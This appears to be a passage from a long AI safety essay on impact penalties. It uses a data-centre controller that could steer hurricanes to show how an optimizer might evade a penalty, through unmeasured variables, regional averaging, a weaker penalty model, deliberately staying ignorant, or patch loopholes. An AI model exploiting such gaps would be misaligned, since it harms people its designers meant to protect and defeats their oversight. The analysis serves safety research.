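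Christiano then proposed a narrower design. The penalty would cover only the next hour, and the AI would sit in an insulated box. After thirty minutes the operators would destroy everything in the box except one stored answer, which they would read when the hour was over. Yudkowsky asked whether the impact measure added anything to the one-hour horizon, the short output and the destruction of the box's contents. Christiano said that it discouraged the AI from breaking out to seize its reward, but otherwise largely conceded. He had wanted only to show that unpredictable butterfly effects were not the obstacle. He seems to have been right about that, but Wedrifid's case shows that predictable butterfly effects are.

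### What happens as forecasts improve

Like Christiano, Armstrong and Levinstein relied on the AI's limited ability to predict. They note that when an AI has trouble predicting an outcome, the outcome's probabilities with the AI on and with it off will be closer together, which helps to separate small inadvertent impacts from larger deliberate ones. This implies that the separation could weaken as the AI gets better at predicting.

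The score of 8 against 0 assumed that the agent could not forecast the season under inaction. That is reasonable for a system that steers by repeated correction. It can't predict where storms would land two months from now if left alone, but it can predict that it will keep nudging them towards factories. But a system that steers with one well-chosen push needs a long-range forecast, which also covers inaction and ordinary cooling.

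Suppose this better-informed system gives each region a chance of either 0.9 or 0.1 under inaction, with the two values equally common and randomly distributed. Ordinary cooling produces another random arrangement, unrelated to the first. The two arrangements differ by 0.8 in about ten regions, so the penalty is about 8. Steering towards the industrial regions also changes about ten regions by 0.8, so it gets the same penalty. With perfect forecasts, both penalties rise to about 10, and the third penalty becomes identical to the first.

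A penalty based on beliefs applies to the effects an agent foresees, whether or not it aims for them. If the agent forecasts poorly, those are mostly the effects it is aiming for. An excellent forecaster also foresees the side effects of everything it does, so the penalty no longer distinguishes them from the effects it intends. This shift could come late, after a system has behaved well throughout testing with a cruder model of the world.

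It also revives Yudkowsky's fear. The better-informed system incurs a penalty of 8 for cooling the building normally, and it can avoid that penalty by finding a fan schedule that leaves the storms where they would have been. That would be harmless, perhaps even desirable. But if no schedule works, the plan with the next-lowest penalty might involve controlling the weather so that the system's later actions no longer disturb it. Christiano's cap still limits how much penalty the system will accept, but it doesn't guarantee that such an intrusive plan would receive a high penalty under D.

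Armstrong and Levinstein faced a related difficulty with another proposal, in which the AI estimates how much data from the future a perfect predictor would need to tell whether the AI had been on. An AI that reshaped the world would leave traces everywhere, while a discreet one would leave few. They concede that a perfect predictor with all the data might detect any AI, however little it did, so they measure how much data is needed instead of whether detection is possible.

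### How steering can still go uncharged

Below that level of foresight, a belief-based penalty has an advantage against deliberate exploitation. An agent that chooses a schedule because it will send storms at factories must expect those storms, and the penalty applies to that expectation. The penalty can still disappear in several ways.

The target may be missing from the list of measured variables. D falls from 8 to 4 if the list covers only the empty regions, and to 0 if it covers neither kind of region. A time limit can also exclude the target, as Christiano's one-hour window would for any hurricane that takes weeks to form. Armstrong's post also considers an AI that takes over the cosmos while hardly changing national incomes or, more plausibly, the instruments that report them. A longer and more varied list makes this harder but does not rule it out.

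Averaging can also hide the shift. If we merge the twenty regions into ten pairs, each with one industrial and one empty member, the expected hurricane count for every pair is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 under steering and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 under inaction, so the penalty is 0. If we instead pair industrial regions with each other and empty ones with each other, each pair's count shifts by 0.8, which brings the penalty back to 8. The penalty for the same steering, with the same number of cells, therefore depends on where we draw the boundaries. Regional averages look promising against an artificial ice age, but this makes them much less reassuring against hurricanes.

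Finally, the penalty may use a weaker model of the world than the planner does. If the planner's model predicts probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 under a schedule while the model behind D still predicts 0.5 everywhere, the steering adds nothing to the penalty. This mismatch could arise unintentionally if designers keep an older, well-tested physics model for the penalty while the planner goes on learning. A technology that would in fact destroy the world would then incur little penalty if the model behind D predicted almost no effect.

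### Does it excuse ignorance?

Yudkowsky also objected that counting only foreseeable effects confuses the agent's knowledge with reality. Such a penalty would seem to permit releasing poison into the environment as long as the agent doesn't know who will get hurt.

The objection is too strong in that form. Suppose the poison will certainly kill one person in a town of a thousand, but nobody can tell which. Each resident's chance of dying from it rises from 0 to 0.001, and these increases add up to 1, the same total as if the agent knew who the victim would be. The expected number of deaths also rises by 1. So the penalty still applies when the agent knows that somebody will be harmed but not who. Ordinary cooling is different because it leaves everybody's odds of a hurricane unchanged.

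The complaint holds when the agent's ignorance is deeper. If the agent doesn't know that the substance is toxic, neither its probabilities nor the penalty change, although everyone in town is in danger. An agent that expects to be penalized for any effects it learns about also has a reason not to run the toxicity test. Basing the penalty on a better-informed model would remove that reason, but if the model is sufficiently well informed, the penalty would also include the hurricanes that ordinary cooling relocates.

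### Krakovna's dilemma

In 2019 Krakovna described a dilemma about whether an impact penalty should count butterfly effects. Taking a different route to work may lead to different people being born, so if such effects count, no action has a low impact and the penalty rules out every action. Humans avoid this problem by holding themselves responsible only for effects that are easy to predict. But if designers give an AI the same exemption, they may encourage it to cause butterfly effects on purpose, which humans mostly cannot do, and to use them to avoid the penalty.

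How bad the second option is depends on what the exemption covers. Exempting a whole channel, such as the weather, would encourage the behaviour Krakovna describes, because even a carefully aimed hurricane would go unpenalized. Exempting whatever the agent itself cannot predict would not exempt an aimed hurricane, since aiming requires prediction. With this exemption, the dilemma applies mainly to agents with very good forecasts, which would be penalized almost as heavily for ordinary cooling as for steering, and to penalties that rely on someone else's weaker forecasts.

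Krakovna described two possible solutions. The first is to measure impact with a weaker world model, which has its own drawbacks. The second is to identify the butterfly effects and add them all to the inaction branch, so that the storms moved by ordinary cooling appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel. This would work for the system that disturbs the weather only incidentally. But steered storms also grow from tiny pushes through a chaotic atmosphere, so a filter that identifies butterfly effects by their physics would cancel them too. For the penalty to still cover steered storms, the filter would have to distinguish the storms the agent had selected.

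### Penalizing changes in what the agent could do

Perhaps the trouble comes from comparing states of the world at all. Attainable utility preservation, a method devised by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, instead compares what the agent would be able to achieve. As Turner explained on AXRP, it subtracts a penalty for how much the agent changes its ability to achieve a range of other goals. In simplified form,

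D = Σ wᵤ · |Vᵤ(act) − Vᵤ(do nothing)|

where each u is some other goal, wᵤ is its weight, and Vᵤ is the best score on u that the agent could expect if it switched to pursuing u afterwards. Both gains and losses count. Smashing a vase is costly because the agent can no longer do well at a goal of having vases, and seizing a power station is costly because it makes the agent better at nearly everything.

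Turner (2022) reports that the method produced conservative behaviour that kept options open, both in toy grid worlds and in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid live or die by simple rules. A small change can spread far across a Game of Life board, so these environments test delayed side effects better than the vase example does, though they are still far simpler than an atmosphere.

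Krakovna thought that this approach might escape the dilemma. In a chaotic world, no action is reversible, not even doing nothing, because each leads to states that the others never reach. But an agent can keep its options even when it can't reach the same states. It can make vases about as well in one weather history as in another, so a change in where storms occur hardly affects Vᵤ for that goal. Krakovna expected chaos to cause no trouble as long as designers could choose a set of goals that irrelevant details don't dominate.

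The twenty regions show how much depends on that proviso. In the first case, there are twenty goals, each scoring 1 if a hurricane hits a particular region and 0 if not, and the storms are beyond the agent's control by the time of the comparison. The agent then expects 0.5 on every goal after doing nothing or cooling normally, and 0.9 or 0.1 after steering. The penalty is 0 for ordinary cooling and 8 for steering, the same as from adding up shifts in belief. It also has the same weakness, because an excellent forecaster would again be penalized about as much for ordinary cooling as for steering. Armstrong and Levinstein had already proposed a similar check, on whether switching the AI on changes the expected value of many different utility functions. Steering would raise the expected value of a function that counts hurricanes over industry from 5 to 9.

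Replacing those goals with random ones, as in Turner's first experiments, greatly reduces the penalty for steering. Each random goal assigns a random score between 0 and 1 to each of the million or so combinations of outcomes. Ordinary cooling still incurs no penalty. Steering changes the expected score on a typical goal by only about 0.03, compared with 0.4 for each regional goal, because the random scores largely average out across combinations. Including the thirty unrelated coin tosses reduces the change to about one in a million. Krakovna similarly worried that random goals in the real world would mostly concern particular arrangements of air molecules. Raising λ would compensate, but it would also increase the penalty for every other change in ability.

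Turner responds to doubts about the choice of goals by arguing that their content may matter little, because nearly all of them depend on power and resources. During the discussion in 2019, he asked what the method would do about the hurricanes if the only other goal were for the agent to stay switched on. The penalty would then depend on how the hurricanes affect the agent's chance of staying on, which has little to do with the victims. If wrecking the industrial nations makes it harder for anyone to switch the agent off, that chance rises and the penalty applies. If the operators live elsewhere and the data centre is unharmed, the chance does not change and the agent can flatten the ports without penalty. Filan's broader concern was that choosing any set of goals amounts to choosing what to measure, and that a choice too far from what humans care about will either block all useful action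 or allow harm.

The method has one clear advantage over penalties on outcomes: it can penalize an agent for gaining the ability to steer before the agent uses it. Suppose the data-centre system cannot yet influence the storms and is considering building the sensors and forecasting model that would let it do so. On each of the twenty regional goals, its best achievable score would rise from 0.5 to 0.9. Building the equipment would therefore incur a total penalty of 8, even if the system never moved a hurricane. A system that already has the equipment when its designers switch it on avoids that penalty, since it would have the same ability if it did nothing.

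## How much more a search achieves than chance in a chaotic system

Sensors and a forecasting model would let the data-centre system choose among thousands of equally gentle ways of running its fans. A well-chosen disturbance can move a storm much farther than a typical one of the same size, so the system could have a larger effect without stronger fans.

### Direction and force

Suppose the cooling system has ten vents and can reset each one every hour for six weeks, which gives it about 10,000 separate settings. Let vᵢ be a small change to setting i, and let gᵢ be how far west one unit of that change eventually moves a particular storm. While the effects are small they simply add, so the storm moves by

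Δy = g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + … + gₙvₙ

Among nudges of the same overall size ε = √(v₁² + … + vₙ²), the most effective one changes each setting in proportion to its gᵢ and moves the storm by ε|g|, where |g| = √(g₁² + … + gₙ²). Any other nudge of the same size moves it by ε|g| cos θ, where θ is the angle between that nudge and the best one.

For a random nudge, cos θ averages zero, because every direction is as likely as its opposite. Its square averages 1/n, because the squared cosines of a direction's angles with n perpendicular axes add up to 1 and a random direction favours none of the axes. The typical effect of a random nudge is therefore

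ε|g| / √n

to the west or to the east with equal probability. With n = 10,000, the best nudge moves the storm 100 times as far as a typical random one, and in the direction the system wants. A penalty on the size of the nudge charges the same for both.

Trying many random nudges hardly helps. The most effective of 1,000 would usually achieve about 3 percent of the best effect, and the most effective of a million about 5 percent. To do better, the system has to learn the gᵢ. It could do this by running its model once for each of the 10,000 settings. If the model is differentiable, meaning its software can trace how an output depends on every input, the system can get all the gᵢ with about as much computation as a few runs.

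The √n advantage would exist without chaos, but chaos makes the gᵢ large enough for a gentle nudge to be worth making. The advantage is small when there are few settings to adjust. With four, the best nudge does only twice as much as a typical one. The sum above also stops working once the disturbed weather has nothing in common with the undisturbed weather. By then a random nudge has moved the storms about as far as a chosen one could, and a search can gain only some influence over where they go.

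### Turning Fiona into Sandy

Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, ran a search of this kind to produce plausible storms that nobody has yet observed. They began with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic to Nova Scotia in September 2022. They looked for small changes to the weather two days earlier that would have sent it west into the United States coast, as happened with Hurricane Sandy in 2012.

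Their search minimized

J = (h − h*)² + (α/N) Σ (T − T₀)² + (β/N) Σ (z₁ − z₀)²

In the first term, h is the forecast height of a particular pressure surface at a point near Sandy's landfall, 48 hours after the start. This surface sinks as a storm deepens, and h* is a very low target for its height. The second term penalizes changes to the starting temperatures T from their real values T₀, averaged over N points. The third penalizes sudden changes in the pressure pattern z during the first hour, which keeps out noise that would die away at once.

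Apart from the third term, this is the penalized objective U − λD with the signs reversed. U is closeness to the target, α corresponds to λ, and D is the average squared change from the weather that occurred. The penalty covers the initial nudge but not the storm it grows into, so it has the same gap as an impact penalty that misses amplification.

Hakim and Agrawal used gradient descent, which calculates how J responds to each starting value, shifts all the values slightly to lower J, and repeats. They ran 1,000 rounds through NeuralGCM, a weather model that combines a conventional physics solver with a learned component. Roughly the first 100 to 200 rounds moved the storm to the target, and the rest made it stronger. The final storm had a central pressure of 919 hectopascals (hPa), and lower pressure means a more intense storm. In the unaltered forecast, the storm was near Nova Scotia with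 a central pressure of 976 hPa. The real Sandy reached 940 hPa.

| Penalty weight α, relative to the main experiment | Lowest pressure after 48 hours |
|---|---|
| Zero | 896 hPa |
| 1 | 919 hPa |
| 5 | 940 hPa |
| 10 | 950 hPa |
| So high that nothing changes | 976 hPa |

Making the penalty ten times larger removed only a little over half of the drop in pressure. Stopping such an optimizer by raising λ would take a large increase, and if the agent also did other work, the same λ would penalize that work too.

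Hakim and Agrawal also made 1,000 forecasts from starting temperatures altered at random, with changes about the same size as those the search had found. None came close to the altered Fiona in position or intensity. The random changes mostly put the storm slightly ahead or behind along its usual track.

The search barely had to change Hurricane Fiona itself. It weakened a trough, a southward dip in the high-altitude winds, and shifted it slightly west, so that the trough and the hurricane later merged. Changes made only outside the hurricane's part of the ocean still produced a storm of 954 hPa, while changes made only inside it did little except delay Fiona's journey north. The altered storm followed nearly the same track as the original for the first 36 of the 48 hours before turning sharply towards the coast, so an overseer who checked the track after a day would have found almost nothing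 wrong.

With the same settings as for Fiona, and windows of two to four days, the search also turned four other Atlantic hurricanes into Sandy-like storms of 922 to 936 hPa.

The comparison with an agent is imperfect, first because the model is coarse. Its grid boxes span 2.8 degrees, about 300 kilometres, so it cannot represent the core of a hurricane. For most of the period it gave Fiona a pressure of 985 to 990 hPa, when the real storm was at 930 to 935. Hakim and Agrawal warn that this may be why the trough seemed to matter so much. Two finer versions of the model, given the altered weather, produced 927 and 929 hPa at nearly the same place. This is reassuring, although even those versions are too coarse for a hurricane's core.

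The search could also adjust the whole atmosphere at once, which no agent can do. The comparison with chance was somewhat unfair, because the random trials changed only temperature while the search could change the winds too. As written, the formula does not penalize changes to the winds, except where they make the pressure pattern jump in the first hour. Some of the gap between 919 hPa and the random forecasts may therefore come from the search having more variables to adjust, not from choosing its changes better. The altered trough was also about as cold as any on record for the time of year, so this version of Fiona is near the limit of what occurs in the real atmosphere.

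*Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) compared optimized and random disturbances to several tropical cyclones in FuXi, an AI weather model, and WRF, a conventional physics-based one. The optimized disturbances consistently had the larger effect in both, which suggests that their advantage is not limited to one model.

### Nudging from a few places

A real agent could act in only a handful of places. In *Steering Tropical Cyclones Using Small Perturbations in an AI Weather Model*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the AI model Aurora to simulate nudging Hurricane Sandy at a few sites six days before landfall. They chose the sites by mapping how quickly neighbouring parcels of air would separate over a set period. Nudges at these sites moved Sandy's track by 323 kilometres, while nudges with the same energy at random sites moved it by 98 kilometres on average.

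That is a factor of 3.3, well short of 100. The √n rule gives 3.3 for about eleven independent settings, which seems the right order for pushing at a few sites. The match is loose because the sites came from a rule of thumb, without refinement by an optimizer. The result also depended on which rule of thumb was used, since two other ways of choosing sites moved the storm by 92 and 55 kilometres, no better than chance.

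Timing mattered as well. For five days the nudged storm stayed within about 50 kilometres of its original track, and it moved farther away only when Sandy turned into the mid-latitude winds. A nudge over the North Pacific one day before that turn moved the track by 617 kilometres.

In *Weather Jiu-Jitsu*, Huang, Liu and Lall (2026) want to develop the method to protect cities. In further simulations, nudges made the 2021 Texas freeze about 10°C milder at its coldest and cut the moisture carried by a 2022 atmospheric river, a long band of wet air, by about 5 percent. The nudges were small compared with the energy of a hurricane, but each still warmed the air at two or three sites by 7 to 10 degrees. Huang and colleagues concede in the Sandy paper that this is beyond current engineering. The exhaust from one building is a far smaller nudge.

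Kerry Emanuel, an atmospheric scientist at MIT, raised a different problem in Gizmodo's *Wild New Study Claims We Can Nudge Hurricanes Away From Land*, which was that the relocated Sandy passed dangerously close to Cape Cod and Nantucket. Although the researchers were trying to prevent a disaster, their initial objective did not account for Nantucket. Huang replied that the aim had been to show a measurable shift, and that a working system would need a better objective and constant correction.

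The simulations also have trouble reproducing butterfly effects. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent AI weather models and found that they have difficulty reproducing the fast early growth of very small errors. Earlier work had found the same failure in Aurora. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace it to coarse-grained training data, which leave out small, fast motions. They trained AI models on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A model trained only on the slow variables, sampled at widely spaced times, had a Lyapunov exponent about one-eighth of the true value.

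Oddly, that model forecast the slow variables much better than one trained on everything. The same trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather, another AI model. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran it in 1-hour steps instead of 24-hour ones, small errors grew more realistically, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, down from 9.3.

An agent planning with such a model could forecast the weather well for a week and still badly misjudge the effect of a tiny nudge. The flaw probably matters less for nudges of several degrees than for a puff of exhaust, because large disturbances grow at similar rates in AI and physics-based models. An impact penalty that used the same model to calculate D would understate how quickly the smallest disturbances spread.

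### How far ahead an agent can aim

Suppose an agent measures the starting state to within an error δ and can tolerate an error of Δ in its forecast. If errors grow at the rate κ, the Lyapunov exponent, the forecast remains usable for a time

t = (1/κ) ln(Δ/δ)

If errors double every two days, for example, measuring a thousand times more precisely buys only about 20 days.

Steering depends on this horizon because the growth that amplifies a nudge also amplifies whatever the agent failed to measure. At the same rate, a nudge that displaces a storm by 1 kilometre grows to a displacement of 300 kilometres in about 16 days, as does an overlooked error of 1 kilometre, and waiting longer enlarges both equally. Emanuel described the result to Gizmodo as a trade-off, in which a gentler nudge has to come earlier and its outcome is less predictable.

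Aiming helps against measurement error. An error in a random direction has only 1/√n of the effect of a well-aimed nudge of equal size, so with n = 10,000 an agent could in principle match the effect of its total error with a nudge one-hundredth the size. Real errors have a larger effect than random ones, because forecasters build each starting state partly from the previous forecast, whose errors have already grown in the directions that matter most. The agent must also allow for how other people, aircraft and data centres disturb the air in the meantime.

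According to the formula, there is no final limit, because ln(Δ/δ) keeps rising as δ shrinks. Lorenz's 1969 argument for a finite limit, the one behind Palmer's halving grid boxes, can be put in terms of swirls of air. An error in swirls of one size takes roughly one turnover to contaminate swirls twice as large, and in the standard theory of turbulence a swirl half the size turns over in about 63 percent of the time. If T is the turnover time of the largest swirls, an error that starts at an arbitrarily small scale reaches them after about

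T(1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) ≈ 2.7T

With T = 5 days, that is about two weeks, no matter how small the original error is. The numbers are illustrative, since the real atmosphere follows this rule only at its smaller scales.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues found, as expected, that the smallest starting errors in two physics-based models grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, so shrinking them further brought less and less benefit. This casts some doubt on the machine-learning study mentioned earlier that reproduced past weather 33 days out. If its model lacked the fast early growth, as other machine-learning models do, the atmosphere would have looked more predictable than it is.

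### Steering by repeated correction

An agent that can keep acting does not need to predict the system two weeks ahead. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott and Celso Grebogi and the mathematician James Yorke published a method for controlling chaos. A chaotic system contains many repeating paths, all of them unstable, so a small disturbance is enough to push the system off any of them. The system eventually comes close to one of these paths, and a controller can then keep it there by slightly adjusting one of the system's parameters.

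Controlling a chaotic system with repeated corrections is much easier than with a single nudge. If errors double every two days and the controller corrects once a day, an error grows by only 41 percent before the next measurement. The controller never has to predict the effect of an error that has grown a thousandfold, because it corrects errors before they grow that much.

Researchers test such methods in control simulation experiments, in which one run of a model stands in for the real world and the controller has imperfect information about it. A common test is Lorenz's three-variable model of 1963, whose path circles one wing of a butterfly shape and switches to the other at irregular times. Liu, Huang and Lall (2025), in *Targeted Adaptive Chaos Control of Regimes and Eddy Strength*, kept it on one wing for 2,000 time steps despite random noise. Their controller used forecasts about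 ten steps ahead and intervened only when the local Lyapunov exponent indicated instability. It intervened at 201 of those steps, and the energy of its nudges was almost always below 0.03 percent of the system's total.

The system was harder to control when it started near the boundary between the wings. Early nudges were then often more than twice as large as most of those in the first run, and their energy exceeded 0.5 percent of the total. Waiting for stronger signs of instability reduced the number of interventions but increased the total energy they used. Liu wrote during the review of the paper that control is not feasible if the starting state is too chaotic. A late nudge had the most effect on Sandy's turn, but control also has to be most precise when the system is most sensitive.

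*Targeted Adaptive Chaos Control of Regimes and Eddy Strength* uses a three-variable model, which is far simpler than the atmosphere. In the paper's open review, an anonymous referee called it "either fanciful or frightening" to base real climate strategies on such models, and doubted that anyone could physically push on the quantities the controller adjusts. The editor told the team to limit its speculation about weather modification to a sentence or two. Another commenter, Justin Finkel, asked whether repeated control might set up a bigger catastrophe later, as putting out every small fire lets fuel build up in a forest. Liu answered that continuous nudging would probably be unaffordable and would add uncertainty. This doesn't settle Finkel's question, which matters for an agent that looks only as far ahead as its next correction.

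Repeated correction is the most feasible kind of steering, and the kind that a penalty computed from the agent's own beliefs handles best, provided the list of measured variables includes the target. In the twenty-region example, it was the case in which adding up shifts in probability penalized steering but not ordinary cooling.

### Chaos as a limit on intelligence

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues that chaos makes a familiar story about superintelligence ridiculous. In the story, an AI in a box says something that slightly changes a listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, starting a chain of events, too intricate for any human to follow, that ends with factories that can kill everyone. AI Impacts argues that somewhere along that chain a chaotic process would make the next step unpredictable to any intelligence.

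In pinball, if each bounce multiplies an error in the ball's path by ten, measuring the ball a thousand times more precisely lets a player predict only three more bounces. A very clever player would soon gain little from more precise measurement, and would have to win through faster reactions or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table.

The argument is convincing against plans that depend on a single push followed by a long wait, but much weaker against an agent that can watch the system and correct its actions. AI Impacts itself concedes that the weather remains partly controllable if the controller adjusts its inputs daily, and that intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic systems.

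An ordinary data-centre controller can disturb the weather but not steer it, because nothing in it connects fan speeds with storms. Adding an excellent forecasting model would help little, since the effect of one building's exhaust on any particular hurricane would almost certainly be lost among the system's measurement errors. To steer a hurricane, the system would need strong nudges at many well-placed sites, fresh observations of the whole region and the freedom to correct itself for days. A company running a large fleet of cloud-seeding aircraft might one day give an agent all of that, though nobody has yet shown that seeding can deliver strong enough nudges.

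Most of these obstacles disappear in a computer simulation, because a program with access to the simulator can read the exact starting state and rerun the same weather any number of times. δ is then zero, so the horizon formula sets no limit. These experiments changed the course of hurricanes only in simulations.

Some targets outside a simulator are also easier to steer than storms. An agent talking to a person, for example, gets a new measurement with every reply. It doesn't have to predict the effect of apricots at breakfast to get the fickle voter to choose Alice, because it can keep talking until the voter agrees. AI Impacts notes that chaos in the brain can make the firing of neurons unpredictable within a second, and concludes that people may be harder to manipulate than some fear, but this unpredictability is less of an obstacle when the agent gets feedback.

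## Why a penalty can push a planner toward unpenalized channels

A data-centre system that could steer hurricanes would do so only if steering scored better than its other options. An impact penalty can change which option scores best. It lowers the score of every plan whose effects it measures, so a plan with unmeasured effects moves up the ranking even though its own score hasn't changed.

### Patches and their neighbours

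The general version of this argument comes from *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. Suppose an agent's best plan is X, and its designers add a penalty to rule X out. The agent will often switch to the plan most like X that the penalty doesn't cover, because whatever made X score well probably makes similar plans score well too.

The entry's example is an AI with the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, so the programmers deduct 100 points for that. It then considers cocaine. They penalize every prohibited drug, and it starts planning research into an unlisted one. They penalize forcing any psychoactive drug on anyone, and it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay people to do it, then to advertise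 heroin. After one more patch, it goes back to taking out the rubbish, and the problem seems solved. Later, when it is too capable for the programmers to edit, it notices that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

In symbols, the agent's objective in round i is Uᵢ and its best available plan is Xᵢ. The programmers subtract a penalty Pᵢ, which gives

Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ − Pᵢ

and the agent behaves acceptably until it learns of new options. Its new best plan, Xᵢ₊₁, is then much like Xᵢ, with the smallest change that avoids Pᵢ.

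Arbital gives three preconditions for this problem. First, the agent must find its plans by searching for whatever meets some criterion, so it keeps searching when one answer is blocked. Second, the domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the alternatives similar to the blocked one. Someone who wants a program never to play in the centre of a noughts-and-crosses board can check that none of the other eight squares works like the centre, but nobody can check every chemical that might work like heroin. Third, the objective must leave out some of what the designers want. Chess programs don't need endless patches, because their designers can specify exactly what counts as winning. A system that cools a building in the real atmosphere easily meets the second and third conditions.

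When a government outlaws a profitable scheme, people sometimes devise a near copy that just complies with the letter of the law. A computer program did something similar in the early 1980s. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, which helped design fleets for a naval wargame tournament, found an advantage in using warships as fuel tenders, because a damaged ship in the front line could then swap places with a fresh one at the rear. The organizers changed the rules for 1982 to slow these swaps, but Lenat reported that the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. One new loophole was for a damaged ship to sink itself so that it would not reduce the agility of the rest of the fleet.

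An impact measure is supposed to end this sequence by penalizing large changes in general. But if the measure has gaps, some plans close to the penalized ones will still go unpenalized. The more a perfect measure would restrict an agent, the more the agent stands to gain from a gap in an imperfect one.

### Four ways to cool a data centre

Suppose the measured impact D depends only on aggregates, such as the average climate and the number of hurricanes. The system has four options, with made-up values for D and the task score U.

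| Option | U | D | Score at λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 11 | λ = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary cooling | 10 | 1 | 9.9 | 9 | −1 | −4 |
| Ice age | 14 | 8 | 13.2 | 6 | −74 | −98 |
| Steered hurricanes | 13 | 1 | 12.9 | 12 | 2 | −1 |

The system chooses the ice age over steering hurricanes when 14 − 8λ is greater than 13 − λ, that is, when λ is below 1/7. From 1/7 to 13 it steers hurricanes, and above 13 it does nothing. It never chooses ordinary cooling, because steering has the same measured impact and scores 3 points more whatever λ is.

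A system that cannot steer has only the first three options. It chooses the ice age when λ is below 4/7, ordinary cooling when λ is between 4/7 and 10, and doing nothing when λ is above 10. Designers who test this system at λ = 1 will see the behaviour they want, and would still see it if λ were somewhat lower or much higher. If someone then gives the system the sensors, forecasts and actuators it needs to steer, it chooses the hurricanes under the same penalty and at the same λ. Raising λ is the obvious response to bad behaviour, but the system will keep choosing the hurricanes until λ is so high that it does nothing at all.

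The same numbers show how much a leak can add to the system's score. Suppose a perfect measure would give steering an impact of 9, with 1 for the cooling and 8 for the shifted odds in the twenty coastal regions. Steering would then lose to the ice age at every λ. The leak lets the system score 13 − λ instead of the score of its best plan under the perfect measure. That gain is zero at λ = 1/7 and rises to 3 points at λ = 4/7, as the penalty lowers the ice age's score. It stays at 3 until λ = 10, then falls to zero at λ = 13. A heavier penalty therefore increases the gain from a leak only while the plan that steering would replace has the higher measured impact. If steering escaped the measure completely, with D = 0, its lead over ordinary cooling would be 3 + λ. Raising λ would then strengthen the system's reason to steer, and no value of λ would stop it.

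### What happens to whatever an objective leaves out

The example assumes that the planner gains by using the unmeasured channel. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that a similar gain must exist when resources are limited. In its model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, and people's utility rises with each of them. Because of physical limits, no attribute can rise indefinitely unless another falls. The agent's objective depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those.

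If the agent's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute its objective doesn't mention ends up at its lowest possible value. If such an attribute were above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute, and score higher, so the state would not be final. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation service that should give equal weight to advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, where the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. An even split gives each a value of 5, for a total of 20. An agent that maximizes only revenue and engagement raises both to about 7.1 and leaves the others at zero, so the total falls to 14.1.

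Their main theorem gives two conditions under which fully optimizing an incomplete objective drives utility below any given level, however low. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, and some attribute missing from the objective must be able to fall far enough.

Under a penalty on totals, the safety of the factories is an unmentioned attribute that trades off against cooling, because the factories' emissions warm the planet. The theorem does not exactly cover this objective, because it assumes an objective that rises with every attribute it includes, whereas an impact penalty applies to both increases and decreases. The short proof still applies. As long as the system can get more cooling by ruining factories without changing D, it has not reached its best plan. The loss is limited here because each factory can be destroyed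 only once.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a result that supports impact penalties. If the agent keeps every attribute that its objective omits at its starting value, then with a suitable objective each gain in its score is an equal gain for people. They acknowledge that holding a large and unknown set of attributes fixed is hard. In a chaotic atmosphere, an agent can at most hold each region's odds of a storm fixed, and a penalty on totals doesn't require it to do so.

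The other proposed remedy is for people to revise the objective at regular intervals, which works if the agent changes the world slowly compared with the time people need to react. Amplification makes that condition hard to check. For example, in the simulation that turned Hurricane Fiona towards the United States, the storm stayed close to its original track for 36 of the 48 hours.

Even an objective that responds to everything people care about can weigh it too crudely, as Neth (2026) points out in *Against Proxy Optimization*. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem by considering states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. If people would find one of those states terrible, some objective that includes every attribute will lead a strong enough optimizer to it. A restaurant agent whose objective includes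 both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. Similarly, a penalty could list all twenty regions and still fail because it gives too little weight to the ones with people in them.

Cross and colleagues also show that, in a bounded and continuous world, an objective can pass tests on any fraction of states short of all of them and still be catastrophic. Such an objective can agree with people everywhere except for a thin spike at the worst possible state. They concede that this construction is not very natural and shows only that such objectives exist. Their model doesn't cover how often training would produce one.

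The result nearest to the patching argument is in Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They observe that designers can usually patch any particular failure once they have found it, but that there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance. They then put a lower bound on how much designers would have to tell a very capable agent to make a fixed, outcome-based objective safe:

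information ≥ (1/p) · KL(v ‖ w)

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome is easiest to bring about. The safety threshold is v, and w is roughly the value that results from optimizing an arbitrary objective. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x))

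applied here to two coins that land heads with probabilities v and w. With v = 0.5, w = 0.01 and p of one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits. That is less than a phone photograph, but Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be astronomically larger. Describing one safe outcome for an agent that maintains a company's software might take terabytes, and the designers would need to describe millions or billions, since most would turn out to be unattainable.

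### Learning the point of a patch

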